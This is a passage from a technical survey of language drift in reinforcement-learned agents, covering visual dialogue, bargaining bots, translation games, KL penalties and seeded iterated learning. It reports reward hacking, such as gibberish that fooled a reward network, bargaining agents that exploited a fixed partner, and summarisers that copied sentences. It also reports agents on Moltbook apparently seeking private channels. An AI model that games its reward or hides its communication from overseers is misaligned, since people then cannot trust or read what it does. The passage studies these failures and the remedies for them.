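Fine-tuning reduced the loops in the samples but did not eliminate them. In the skiing dialogue, the fine-tuned questioner alternately asked about trees and buildings, three times each. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (2019), Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including Das, investigated why these agents repeat themselves.

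They traced the problem to the questioner's summary of the dialogue. If the summary changes little from one round to the next, the questioner is likely to repeat its question and get the same answer, which changes the summary even less. The repeated exchange adds no information, and older information fades from the summary, so the guess stops improving and then gets worse.

Their first remedy was to discourage successive summaries from pointing in the same direction, if one thinks of each summary as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The network learned to reverse the arrow in every round and asked the same questions in alternate rounds. They then compared the lengths of the arrows instead. If $s_t$ is the summary after round $t$, the difference in length is

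$$\Delta_t = \big|\,\lVert s_{t-1}\rVert - \lVert s_t\rVert\,\big|,$$

and training adds to its objective a small multiple of a term that grows with this difference.

When the difference is below 0.1, the term is half the square of the difference. When the difference is 0.1 or more, the term is 0.1 × (difference − 0.05).

Murahari and colleagues call this a penalty on repetition, although in this form it works as a bonus for change. A difference of 0.05 adds 0.00125, and a difference of 0.3 adds 0.025, twenty times as much. Above a difference of 0.1, the bonus grows only linearly, which limits the bonus for extreme changes. The researchers applied it during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

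| How the agents learned | Different questions per ten-round dialogue | Questions not found in the training data | Misfit to human questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.57 | 51 | 10.05 |
| Imitation, then reward | 6.70 | 71 | 9.94 |
| Imitation with the bonus | 7.45 | 146 | 10.10 |
| Imitation, then reward, both with the bonus | 8.19 | 449 | 10.80 |

The first two rows qualify the earlier claim that loops are much rarer after fine-tuning. In this larger count, agents trained with reward alone asked only 0.13 more distinct questions per dialogue. Agents trained with reward and the bonus showed a much larger increase, and they also guessed pictures significantly better than the original agents.

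A questioner could have earned the bonus by asking varied but irrelevant questions. Murahari and colleagues checked for this with the misfit score in the last column. This score is the negative log-likelihood of human questions, so it is lower when the questioner gives higher probability to what people asked. They describe the agents as comparably relevant, but the pair with the most varied questions had the worst score of the four, so it gained variety by moving somewhat away from the questions people ask. The count of 449 new questions is also ambiguous, because it comes from matching strings of text, which cannot distinguish an imaginative question from a malformed one.

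On questions that people had asked, an answerer exposed to more varied questions did not do significantly better than the answerer from the original method. Murahari and colleagues had hoped that the variety would teach it to talk about more of the picture.

### Do the agents stay in English?

Das and colleagues conclude from a study with people that their fine-tuned agents "do not deviate off English". Participants saw a finished ten-round dialogue and 16 pictures, and gave their five best guesses at the picture under discussion. The right picture had a mean rank of 3.70 with dialogues from the pretrained agents and 2.73 with dialogues from the fine-tuned agents, where 1 would be perfect.

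This is good evidence that the fine-tuned dialogues contained information that people could use. If the agents had swapped the meanings of common words, such as "indoors" and "outdoors", people would have looked for the wrong picture and guessed less accurately. Large semantic drift in the words that mattered is therefore unlikely.

The study does not rule out other kinds of drift. People can pick out a picture from a few key words, so a garbled dialogue about snow, trees and jackets might have done as well as a grammatical one. The dialogues used for comparison also spent half their length on goggles, so a pair of agents could beat them by repeating itself less. To detect pragmatic drift, the researchers would have had to compare people with the trained questioner on the same dialogues and the same 16 pictures. People also did not take part in the conversations; separate experiments test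 that.

A second measurement compares the answerer with people more directly. For each human question, VisDial supplies 100 candidate answers, including the person's actual answer. The answerer ranks them by the probability it gives them. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), where each question counts 1 if the person's answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| What learned after pretraining | MRR (higher is better) | Mean rank (lower is better) |
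|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.436 | 21.83 |
| The answerer and the image predictor | 0.428 | 21.52 |
| Both agents' language, without the image predictor | 0.432 | 21.54 |
| Everything | 0.428 | 21.54 |
| The answerer and the image predictor, with human answers still in training | 0.437 | 21.13 |

Fine-tuning everything lowered the MRR from 0.436 to 0.428 but slightly improved the mean rank, so the answerer had changed very little by this test. Das and colleagues suggest that its answers were correct but didn't match what the person had said. That is plausible, since *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (2019) explains that a program assembled the candidates from other answers in the dataset, and that some of them mean the same thing. An answerer that prefers "yes, it is" to the recorded "yes" loses points for an equally correct answer.

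The last row of the table isolates the effect of human data during fine-tuning. The questioner is fixed, as in the second row, and the only change is that the answerer kept learning from human answers alongside the reward. The MRR rose from 0.428 to 0.437, a small gain that required no new human data.

But a high MRR does not guarantee readable dialogue. In the test, the answerer only has to rank candidate answers, most of them well formed, given a human question and a human dialogue history. During self-play it has to write its own replies to another agent. Agarwal and colleagues found a large gap between performance on the test and in self-play. They followed the same procedure on a later release of VisDial, with 15 epochs of pretraining and a curriculum that went from nine human rounds to none. Their pair's MRR was 0.610 after pretraining and fell to 0.459 after fine-tuning, which is still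 above every figure in the table.

This pair's dialogue was often barely English. One question was "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answer was "you couldn't be late teens, his". Agarwal and colleagues asked 61 people to rank four systems' dialogues about 102 pictures from best to worst. The fine-tuned pair's average ranks for relevance, grammar and coherence were between 3.57 and 3.77, so people usually put it last. The pretrained pair's were between 1.97 and 2.20. The other two systems were versions of a remedy in which agents talk to several partners.

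The experiment differs from the original because Agarwal and colleagues designed different networks and credited each exchange with later rewards as well as its own. Either change could have made drift faster or easier. But the result contradicts any general claim that pretraining followed by this curriculum keeps agents speaking English. By the end of the curriculum, the agents were no longer training on human words.

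Murahari and colleagues also report that their agents kept using English, and they tested this more directly. For each version of the agents, 200 people rated dialogues about 50 pictures. The raters judged the dialogues of the fine-tuned agents with the bonus to be significantly more fluent, consistent and detailed than those of the pretrained agents or of agents trained by the original method. They based fluency partly on grammatical errors, which the picture-guessing study had not measured.

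Their curriculum differed from the original in one detail that may explain the result. It reduced the human rounds from nine to four and then started again at nine, so the agents never trained on reward alone and still learned from a person's words in at least four of the ten rounds of every dialogue.

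## The view that a human-language objective must stay on during fine-tuning

On this view, pretraining only starts an agent off in English, and reward can then move it away from English, so the agent has to keep training on human language for as long as it learns from reward. The visual dialogue answerer was trained this way, since it kept learning from human answers.

Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at a time, so a designer who relies on pretraining alone could preserve most of the agent's English by keeping the run short. But the designer would then have to stop training while the reward is still rising, and can't tell from the reward when the English has started to deteriorate. Experiments with negotiation and translation show that much of the language can be lost.

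### Learning to bargain

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and these values total 10 points. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both get everything they want. If they fail to agree, or report different deals at the end, both get nothing.

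In one game, the pool was a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The book was worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The agent held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, and the person took the balls and scored 6.

The human data were 5,808 dialogues between workers on Mechanical Turk. The agents first learned to predict what these people wrote and how they divided the items. This made the agents fluent, but they gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned them to win more points. The reward was an agent's score minus its running average, so a below-average score made the words that led to it less probable.

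When both agents learned from reward, their language diverged from English. The researchers therefore let only one agent learn, with a partner that kept its pretrained weights, and gave the learner one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

A fixed partner keeps the pair from gradually changing a word's meaning together, as in the "dax" example. But the partner still responds to every string of words, including strings nobody would write, and the learner may find one that happens to make the partner concede. The supervised updates counteract this by repeatedly making the learner more likely to use people's words.

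Lewis and colleagues didn't test the two remedies separately or publish a measurement of the drift without them, so their experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. They did measure how well the finished agents predicted human messages, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 5 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Perplexity rose from 5.47 for the pretrained agent to 5.86 for the fine-tuned one. This is a small change, and part of it may come from new bargaining tactics rather than worse English.

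### Success with people

The agents then bargained with people. Some planned ahead by drafting ten messages before each turn, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best expected score.

| Agent | Agent's average score | Human partner's average score | Games that ended in a deal | Agent's average score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
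| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Imitation, then reward | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation, with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Imitation, then reward, with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues report that agents trained with reward outperformed supervised agents in negotiations with people, but this is true only of the games that ended in a deal. When failed deals count as zero, training with reward lowered the average score against people from 4.7 to 4.3 without planning and from 5.2 to 4.6 with it. Against the pretrained partner, it had raised the score from 5.4 to 7.1.

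The agents had learned tactics that worked on their training partner. They tended to rephrase the same demand every turn until the partner gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent with both reward training and planning also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern in the human dialogues, where such words usually come near the end and are rarely followed by more bargaining.

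This resembles pragmatic drift, because the agent used "deal", an ordinary English word in a well-formed message, to get its way rather than to conclude an agreement. Human data during fine-tuning kept the sentences readable but did not make the agent use them as a person would.

### The "secret language" story

Facebook, whose laboratory ran these experiments, openly described the drift in its own post about the research. It explained that the agents developed their own language when both of them learned, and that the learner trained on humanlike language at the same time to prevent this. Snopes dates the post to 14 June 2017 and traces how the coverage that made the experiments famous became more sensational over the summer.

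Much of it centred on a conversation between two bots called Bob and Alice. Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* reprinted the conversation, along with the claim that engineers had shut the bots down. Alice repeats "balls have zero to me to me to me", and Bob answers "you i i i everything else".

Facebook's researchers changed the experiment's settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, not out of fear, and the research continued (Kahn, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). Dhruv Batra, who worked on both these agents and the visual dialogue agents, wrote in a post on 31 July that the coverage of the supposed shutdown was "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it confused changing parameters with unplugging an AI (quoted in Newslaundry, *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI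 after bots invent own*, 2017).

"Secret" is also misleading, because the agents had no reward for hiding anything. Batra explained that "There was no reward to sticking to English language", according to a summary on Slashdot, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. Kahn reads one odd message, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. His reading is plausible, but Lewis and colleagues published no analysis of such messages.

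Kahn returned to the story because in 2026 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, had appeared to ask for private channels. He argues that the resemblance is superficial. The Moltbook agents were language models that were no longer learning, so they were probably imitating science fiction and human posts. The negotiators' language, however, changed because reward was still changing their weights.

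### Both objectives in one update

Designers can also combine the two kinds of training in every update instead of alternating between them. Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*, did this with a teacher bot that conveys the contents of a text to a student bot that cannot see it. The student's weights stay fixed, and the teacher's training lowers

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{human}}.$$

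Here $L_{\text{human}}$ is the imitation loss, $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, and $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would remove the human term. Cai and colleagues keep that term because they expect reward alone to make the teacher inarticulate and ungrammatical.

The human conversations and the task can cover different subjects. Cai and colleagues took the conversations from a collection about Wikipedia topics, while the teacher practised on news articles or research abstracts that had no human dialogues about them. This makes the method cheaper because the designer doesn't need new conversations for each use.

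With news articles, a score for the overlap between the teacher's words and the article rose from 38.9 after imitation to 65.8 after fine-tuning. People who talked to the bots rated readability on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average hardly changed, going from 2.67 to 2.71 with news articles and from 2.55 to 2.53 with research papers. The reward therefore didn't noticeably damage the English. But none of the four bots that people rated had trained on reward without the human-language objective, so the ratings don't show that the objective protected the English.

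### Translation as a game for two agents

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses translation as a clearer test, because researchers know exactly what each message should mean. The speaker receives a French sentence and sends an English one. The listener, which doesn't see the French, translates the English into German. The pair succeeds if the German is right.

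Both agents first learned to translate from human translations of TED talks. They then played the game with captions for about 30,000 photographs, each of which has a caption in all three languages. The listener learned to produce the German caption $g$ from the speaker's message $m$. The speaker's reward was the log-probability that the listener gave to that caption,

$$r = \log p_{\text{listener}}(g \mid m).$$

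Lee and colleagues used the English captions only to measure how far the speaker's messages had moved from English, not to calculate this reward.

The speaker also had no incentive to end a message, so it tended to repeat the same word over and over. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

### How BLEU scores a translation

They scored both the English and the German with BLEU, a standard measure that compares a translation with a person's. Let $p_n$ be the share of the $n$-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the human version. Then

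$$\text{BLEU} = 100\,b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the human version, in which case it is less than 1. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human version.

One of the captions is "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", which one of the trained speakers translated as "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". The caption contains ten of the translation's 11 words, seven of its ten pairs of words, four of its nine triples and one of its eight sequences of four. The translation is one word shorter than the caption, so $b$ is about 0.91 and BLEU is about 40.

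So even a good translation can score well below 100. If the speaker had written "white" instead of "black", the score would have fallen to about 33, and "dark", which is nearly right, would have lowered it just as much. BLEU measures matching words, so it detects a change of meaning only when the words change too. Scores for single sentences are also erratic, so researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set.

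### What reward did to the English

The table gives the scores for the main versions. In the last column, the agents' German depends on the English messages in between.

| How the agents trained after pretraining | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
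| Reward and a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, the same language model and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with reward alone raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by almost 15, more than half its value. Most of the German improvement came from the listener learning to translate captions after starting with TED talks, not from the drift in English. When Lee and colleagues kept the speaker fixed and trained only the listener, the German score still reached 22.37. Letting the speaker change added only about 2 points.

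For the old man in the black jacket, the speaker trained on reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and kept repeating the last word. The message has no word for a man, yet the listener wrote the German for "an older man in a black shirt looks at the table", which is wrong only about the jacket. The speaker and listener shared a code that mostly worked, but a person reading only the English would not have understood the message.

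Some words had acquired new meanings. In one run, the speaker used "punk" to mean a child for 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose English version contained "child". The training data never used "punk" that way, so the agents must have developed the meaning during the game. One message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly wrote that a child was sitting on a rock.

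The negotiators' drift could have been partly due to bargaining, in which the players' interests conflict. These translators shared a goal and started with a good command of English, but their messages still became hard to read.

### A reward for fluent English

The obvious remedy is to reward the speaker for messages that look like English. Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on human text and added its judgement to the reward:

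$$r_{\text{LM}} = \log p_{\text{listener}}(g \mid m) + \lambda\log p_{\text{LM}}(m).$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, increases with the probability the language model assigns to a message. English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63 with a language model trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and to about 25 with language models trained on image captions.

The choice of text mattered more than the amount. A language model trained on Wikipedia and two sets of captions together scored 23.60, lower than a model trained on either set of captions alone. Producing readable English apparently requires training on text that suits the task.

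But the language model receives only the message, not the French sentence, so its score can't reflect whether the message is true. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the speaker has to convey two elephants and a lion. The speaker would earn both parts of the reward for "Democracy is a political system", which is good English, if the listener had learned to translate it as two elephants and a lion.

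The language model excludes "floopy globber", another of Lee and colleagues' examples, but it does not stop the agents from rearranging the meanings of fluent sentences. As in the signalling game, they could swap the meanings of two equally probable sentences without changing either part of the reward.

The trained speaker left out details, though it didn't go as far as talking about democracy. For the old man it wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The word "black" was missing from both this message and the German. In a test on TED talks, when a person's translation contained an adjective, the speaker trained on reward alone used the same adjective 32% of the time, compared with 21% when the language model was added. The language model made the messages more fluent overall but less informative about this kind of detail.

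### Tying words to pictures

To hold the words to their meanings, Lee and colleagues used the photographs. A separate network had already learned from human captions which descriptions go with which pictures. The speaker earned an extra reward when this network could match its message with the right photograph:

$$r_{\text{LM+G}} = r_{\text{LM}} + \mu\log p_{\text{picture}}(v \mid m),$$

where $v$ is the picture and $\mu$ another weight. Neither agent sees the picture. It affects only the reward, and because the matching network's weights stay fixed, the agents can't agree on a new meaning with it. Now a speaker that called a child a "punk" would lose reward even if the listener understood.

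Adding pictures to the version with the Wikipedia language model raised English BLEU from 21.63 to 23.65 and German BLEU from 26.88 to 27.87. The speaker described the old man with his black jacket. Its use of the right adjectives on TED talks recovered to 33%. Lee and colleagues found no words with swapped meanings in this version.

Pictures helped little without the language model, raising English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20. The right words can match a photograph even when they are jumbled, so the speaker needed the language model to restrict word order as well as the pictures to restrict meaning.

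The gain from pictures is fairly small. Each score is the average of three runs, and with the Wikipedia language model the runs varied by about as much as the 2-point gain. Lee and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test compares sentences from one typical run of each version, so it doesn't show how much another run would differ. Adding pictures raised the English score with all four language models they tried, by between 1.1 and 2.0 points, which is better evidence of a gain.

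The method also depends on what a picture can show. It can correct a speaker that confuses children with punks, but it helps little with words such as "tomorrow" or "because". For a conversation about prices or plans, the designer would need another check on meaning.

With both human-language rewards, the agents kept their English and produced better German than with the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues think the extra rewards confined the agents to a smaller and more stable set of possible codes. The listener had also learned English first, so an English message gave it more usable information than a new code. A translator trained directly from French captions to German ones scored 30.73, which leaves some room for improvement, but not much.

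### A penalty for leaving the pretrained policy

The designer can also use the pretrained agent itself as the standard. A KL penalty makes a deduction from the reward when an agent becomes more likely to send a message than it was after pretraining. Let $\pi_0(m)$ be the pretrained probability of message $m$ in a given situation, and $\pi(m)$ its probability now. The reward becomes

$$r(m) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)},$$

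where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the probability of a message has gone from 1% to 10% and $\beta$ is 0.5, the deduction is 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15. If the message has become less probable, the deduction turns into a bonus.

The average of the log term over the agent's messages is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Training therefore tries to maximise

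$$J(\pi)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,r(m)-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}.$$

A short calculation gives the best policy. Multiply each pretrained probability by $e^{r(m)/\beta}$, and divide by a constant so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(m)=\frac{\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_m\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(m)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m)}{\pi_0(m)}+\beta\log Z.$$

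If we put this into the formula for $J$, the pretrained probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi^*(m)}.$$

The constant $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

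*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a belief update, in which the pretrained probabilities are the prior and the reward is evidence about which messages are good. A large $\beta$ makes this evidence weak, so the update is small. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that the penalty follows from training the agent to approximate the updated policy.

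### Two messages with different rewards

Suppose the pretrained agent can send only two messages, an English sentence with probability 0.9 and a string of code with probability 0.1, and the code earns 1 point more than the English. At $\beta = 0.5$, the code's weight becomes 0.1 × e<sup>2</sup>, or 0.739, compared with 0.9 for the English, so its probability is 0.739/1.639, about 45%. At $\beta = 0.2$, its weight is 0.1 × e<sup>5</sup>, or 14.8, and its probability rises to 94%.

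A penalty on divergence discourages the agent from leaving English but doesn't forbid it. The agent will still leave English if doing so increases the task reward by more than the penalty.

When both messages get the same reward, the factor $e^{r(m)/\beta}$ is the same for both and cancels out. The code therefore keeps its 10% share at any $\beta$, so the agent's language doesn't shift when reward doesn't favor a shift. With reward alone, the two messages would be equally good and the agent could drift from one to the other.

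A plain reward for likelihood, like the one Lee and colleagues took from their language model, has a different effect. If it uses the same pretrained probabilities, the agent earns $r(m)+\lambda\log\pi_0(m)$ for sending message $m$. Each message then has a fixed value, so the agent does best by always sending the one with the highest value.

| Extra reward for the code | Weight ($\beta$ or $\lambda$) | Code's share with the KL penalty | Code's share with the likelihood reward |
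|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 94% | 100% |

If we replace the code with another English sentence that is just as good but less common, the KL penalty preserves the agent's mixture of the two sentences, while the likelihood reward removes the rarer one. With thousands of possible sentences, the likelihood reward pushes the agent towards a few very common ones.

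The two methods differ by a single term. Multiplying out the KL penalty gives

$$-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}=\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\pi_0(m)-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\pi(m).$$

The first part is the likelihood reward, and the second is a bonus for entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many messages. Lee and colleagues also gave their speaker a separately weighted entropy bonus to make it try new messages. The speaker still overused common words and punctuation when it had the language model but no pictures, so a bonus of the wrong size may not be enough.

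### What the penalty does not prevent

The pretrained agent's probabilities depend on the situation, so the KL penalty has some control over meaning. A pretrained speaker given a French sentence about a child would hardly ever write "punk", so the penalty would strongly discourage that word. The language model trained on Wikipedia text had no information about the French sentence. However, Lee and colleagues did not try a KL penalty in their game.

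The protection is weaker where the pretrained agent was unsure. For a message to become as common as its English alternative, its extra reward has to reach

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{English})}{\pi_0(\text{other})}.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.1 points in the example with 90% and 10%. It is 6.9 points if the pretrained agent gives the English message a million times the probability of the garbled one. But if an answerer can't tell from a picture whether a man is wearing a helmet, and gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the threshold is zero, so any small reward advantage for the false answer will make it more common. A KL penalty therefore discourages garbled messages much more than plausible mistakes.

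A penalty on the speaker also leaves the listener free to change its interpretations. The speaker can keep using a vague caption such as "Mike has a hat" with little penalty while the listener learns a private meaning for it. To prevent that, the designer would have to restrict the listener too.

### The penalty in large language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, and credited the idea to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. People picked the best of four possible continuations of a text, a second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

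The researchers had three reasons for the penalty. Its entropy bonus preserves variety. It also keeps the model close to the kind of text people had chosen between, because the reward network's predictions may be worthless on other text. Finally, people judged the continuations only on style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In an experiment without the penalty, a model was trained to continue passages from books in a positive tone, with a reward from a network that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. The model ended up producing the same gibberish for three different passages, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward network rated such text as 99.97% likely to be positive.

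Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus without the rest of the KL penalty. The output was more varied but still gibberish. The agent needs the likelihood part of the penalty to stay in English, and the entropy part to avoid settling on the most common English.

In this experiment, the reward network's weights never changed, and the model had no other agent with which to develop a code. It found strings that the reward network scored highly. Keeping the partner fixed, as in the negotiation game, stops two agents from adapting to each other but still lets one exploit the other's errors.

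With the penalty, the continuations read like ordinary fiction, for example "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". People preferred the fine-tuned models' continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for vivid description. These models learned from only 5,000 human comparisons.

Choosing $\beta$ in advance was awkward because runs with the same value sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach it. The target for positive tone was 10. At that distance, the fine-tuned model gives its typical continuation of 24 words or pieces of words about 22,000 times the probability that the original gave it, a factor of only about 1.5 per word or piece. Allowing a greater distance raised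 the reward further and made the text less natural.

Training may also fall short of the best policy given by the formula. In the product-review experiment, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that policy's reward, and the trained model's reward was well below it after two million practice continuations. More training closed most of the gap.

Readable English didn't guarantee the behaviour the researchers wanted. When they trained the model to summarise news articles, it copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. People had rewarded accuracy, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some of them may also have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The penalty keeps the model's output close to ordinary text, but which ordinary text it produces still depends on the reward.

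Researchers were still working with this objective in 2026, when *Agentic Monte Carlo* presented a method that simulates reinforcement learning for agents that users can't retrain. One paper doesn't show how many developers train with the penalty, and the penalty's value also depends on the alternative. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has reached a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, a penalty may produce a higher measured reward than early stopping without improving what the reward is meant to represent. This gives some support to relying on pretraining and a short period of fine-tuning, but developers would still have to compare the agent with its pretrained version throughout training to know when to stop.

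## The view that agents should imitate afresh and talk to many partners

Agents need time and a constant partner to develop a private code. In the "dax" example, the speaker could stop saying "apple" without losing reward because the same listener adjusted to every change. Some researchers therefore change how the agents train instead of adding to the reward. They periodically interrupt training to make an agent relearn the language from examples, or they give each agent several partners or tasks.

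These methods need little or no human data after pretraining. Supervised updates on human dialogues are only as good as the dialogues, which may be few, full of errors or barely related to the task.

### Copy, practise, imitate

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, interrupt the training by having agents learn repeatedly from altered copies of themselves. Seeded iterated learning (SIL) starts with a pretrained speaker and listener, the students, and works as follows:

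1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a short time.
3. Give the teacher speaker a large number of situations and record its message in each, always taking the most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker to predict these messages, again for a short time.
5. Keep the student speaker fixed and train the student listener on the task, so that it adapts to the new messages.
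6. Copy the students again and repeat until the task score stops rising.

In the translation game that Lee and colleagues designed, each cycle had 4,000 updates for the teachers, 200 for the student speaker and 300 for the student listener. The student speaker never trains on the task itself and learns about it only from the teacher's messages.

Strictly speaking, the teachers don't use reinforcement learning either. Lu and colleagues train them with the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator, which is less noisy. The listener receives one definite word at a time, but training treats each word as a blend of the whole vocabulary when it traces the listener's error back to the speaker's weights. The objective is still only success at the task, so the English can drift just as it does with REINFORCE.

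### Why imitation might filter out changes

The method comes from iterated learning, a model of language evolution in which each generation learns from examples produced by the one before. A learner that sees only a few examples can't memorise a message for every situation, so it has to rely on patterns that also cover new cases. Researchers call this limit on examples the learning bottleneck. Irregular forms that appear in few examples tend to disappear.

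Neural networks can memorise a great deal, so SIL limits the number of imitation updates instead of the number of examples. Suppose the teacher has started writing "beach beach" in captions that mention a kite, but still writes "beach" everywhere else. A student that trains only briefly on these captions will probably learn the common pattern and stop before it learns the exception. Using only the teacher's most probable word in the student's examples also removes some changes in the teacher's language. If the teacher would produce "man" 70% of the time and "teaching" 30% of the time, the examples contain only "man".

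But this filter removes irregular changes, and a departure from English can be regular. If the teacher swapped "red" and "green" in every message, a student would learn the swap as easily as the ordinary meanings.

The students' starting point matters. In ordinary iterated learning, each generation starts without a language. Lu and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that the final language can depend on the learners' own biases and not on the language the chain began with, so this method might not preserve English. In SIL, each student instead continues from the previous student, which already has most of its English. Lu and colleagues also tried starting every student from the pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped improving.

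### A test with 25 words

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL in a signalling game. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, for a total of 3,125 objects. A fixed language, standing in for English, has 25 words, one for each value. The agents learned this language from only ten objects, because with more they mastered it completely and did not drift. They then practised the task on 30 other objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

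After pretraining, the speaker used the right word about 65% of the time, and the listener recovered about 65% of the properties. Training on the task alone raised both scores on the test objects. But the listener then recovered more properties than the speaker named correctly, so the pair must have conveyed some of them with the wrong words. In one example of drift, the speaker gradually replaced the right word for a value, word 22 on the list, with word 21.

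The main rival method was supervised self-play (S2P), in which agents learn from both the task and human data in every update, like the teacher bot of Cai and colleagues. A weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly they imitate the human data. S2P also left a gap between the pair's two scores, and its language score became unstable late in training. Lu and colleagues suspect that the speaker had overfitted to its ten examples. SIL ended with higher scores than both alternatives for words and for properties.

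The length of each phase mattered. Imitation kept disrupting the teachers' progress when they practised too briefly, but when they practised too long, they had already drifted before the student began to imitate them.

Lu and colleagues expected very long imitation to harm the language, because the student would also copy the teacher's irregularities. This happened when the student learned the teacher's full set of probabilities, but not when it learned from the most probable words alone. Much of the filtering may therefore come from discarding the teacher's less likely choices.

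### Results in the translation game

The table gives results for translation from French through English to German. Each score is an average of five runs, measured when the German was best. The fluency score is lower when a language model trained on picture captions gives the English a higher probability. The last column gives the share of messages from which a separate program could pick the right picture out of 20.

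| Training after pretraining | German BLEU | English BLEU | Fluency (lower is better) | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Listener only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, with a limit on message length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| S2P, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, $\alpha$ = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
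| S2P, $\alpha$ = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

SIL raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. Its advantage over S2P depends on S2P's weight, $\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 1, S2P came within one point of SIL's German score, and its English was slightly better for identifying the picture. At 0.1, S2P lost ten points in English, and at 5 its German score was 3.7 points below SIL's. SIL has no such weight, but the designer has to choose the lengths of its phases.

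The last two columns support the idea that imitation filters form more than meaning. SIL made the English more fluent than after pretraining, but no better at identifying the picture. In most cycles, the student's messages after imitation were also more fluent than its teacher's.

Lu and colleagues then stopped SIL after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and let the agents continue training on the task alone. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. Going through many cycles of imitation therefore does not make an agent more resistant to drift once the cycles stop.

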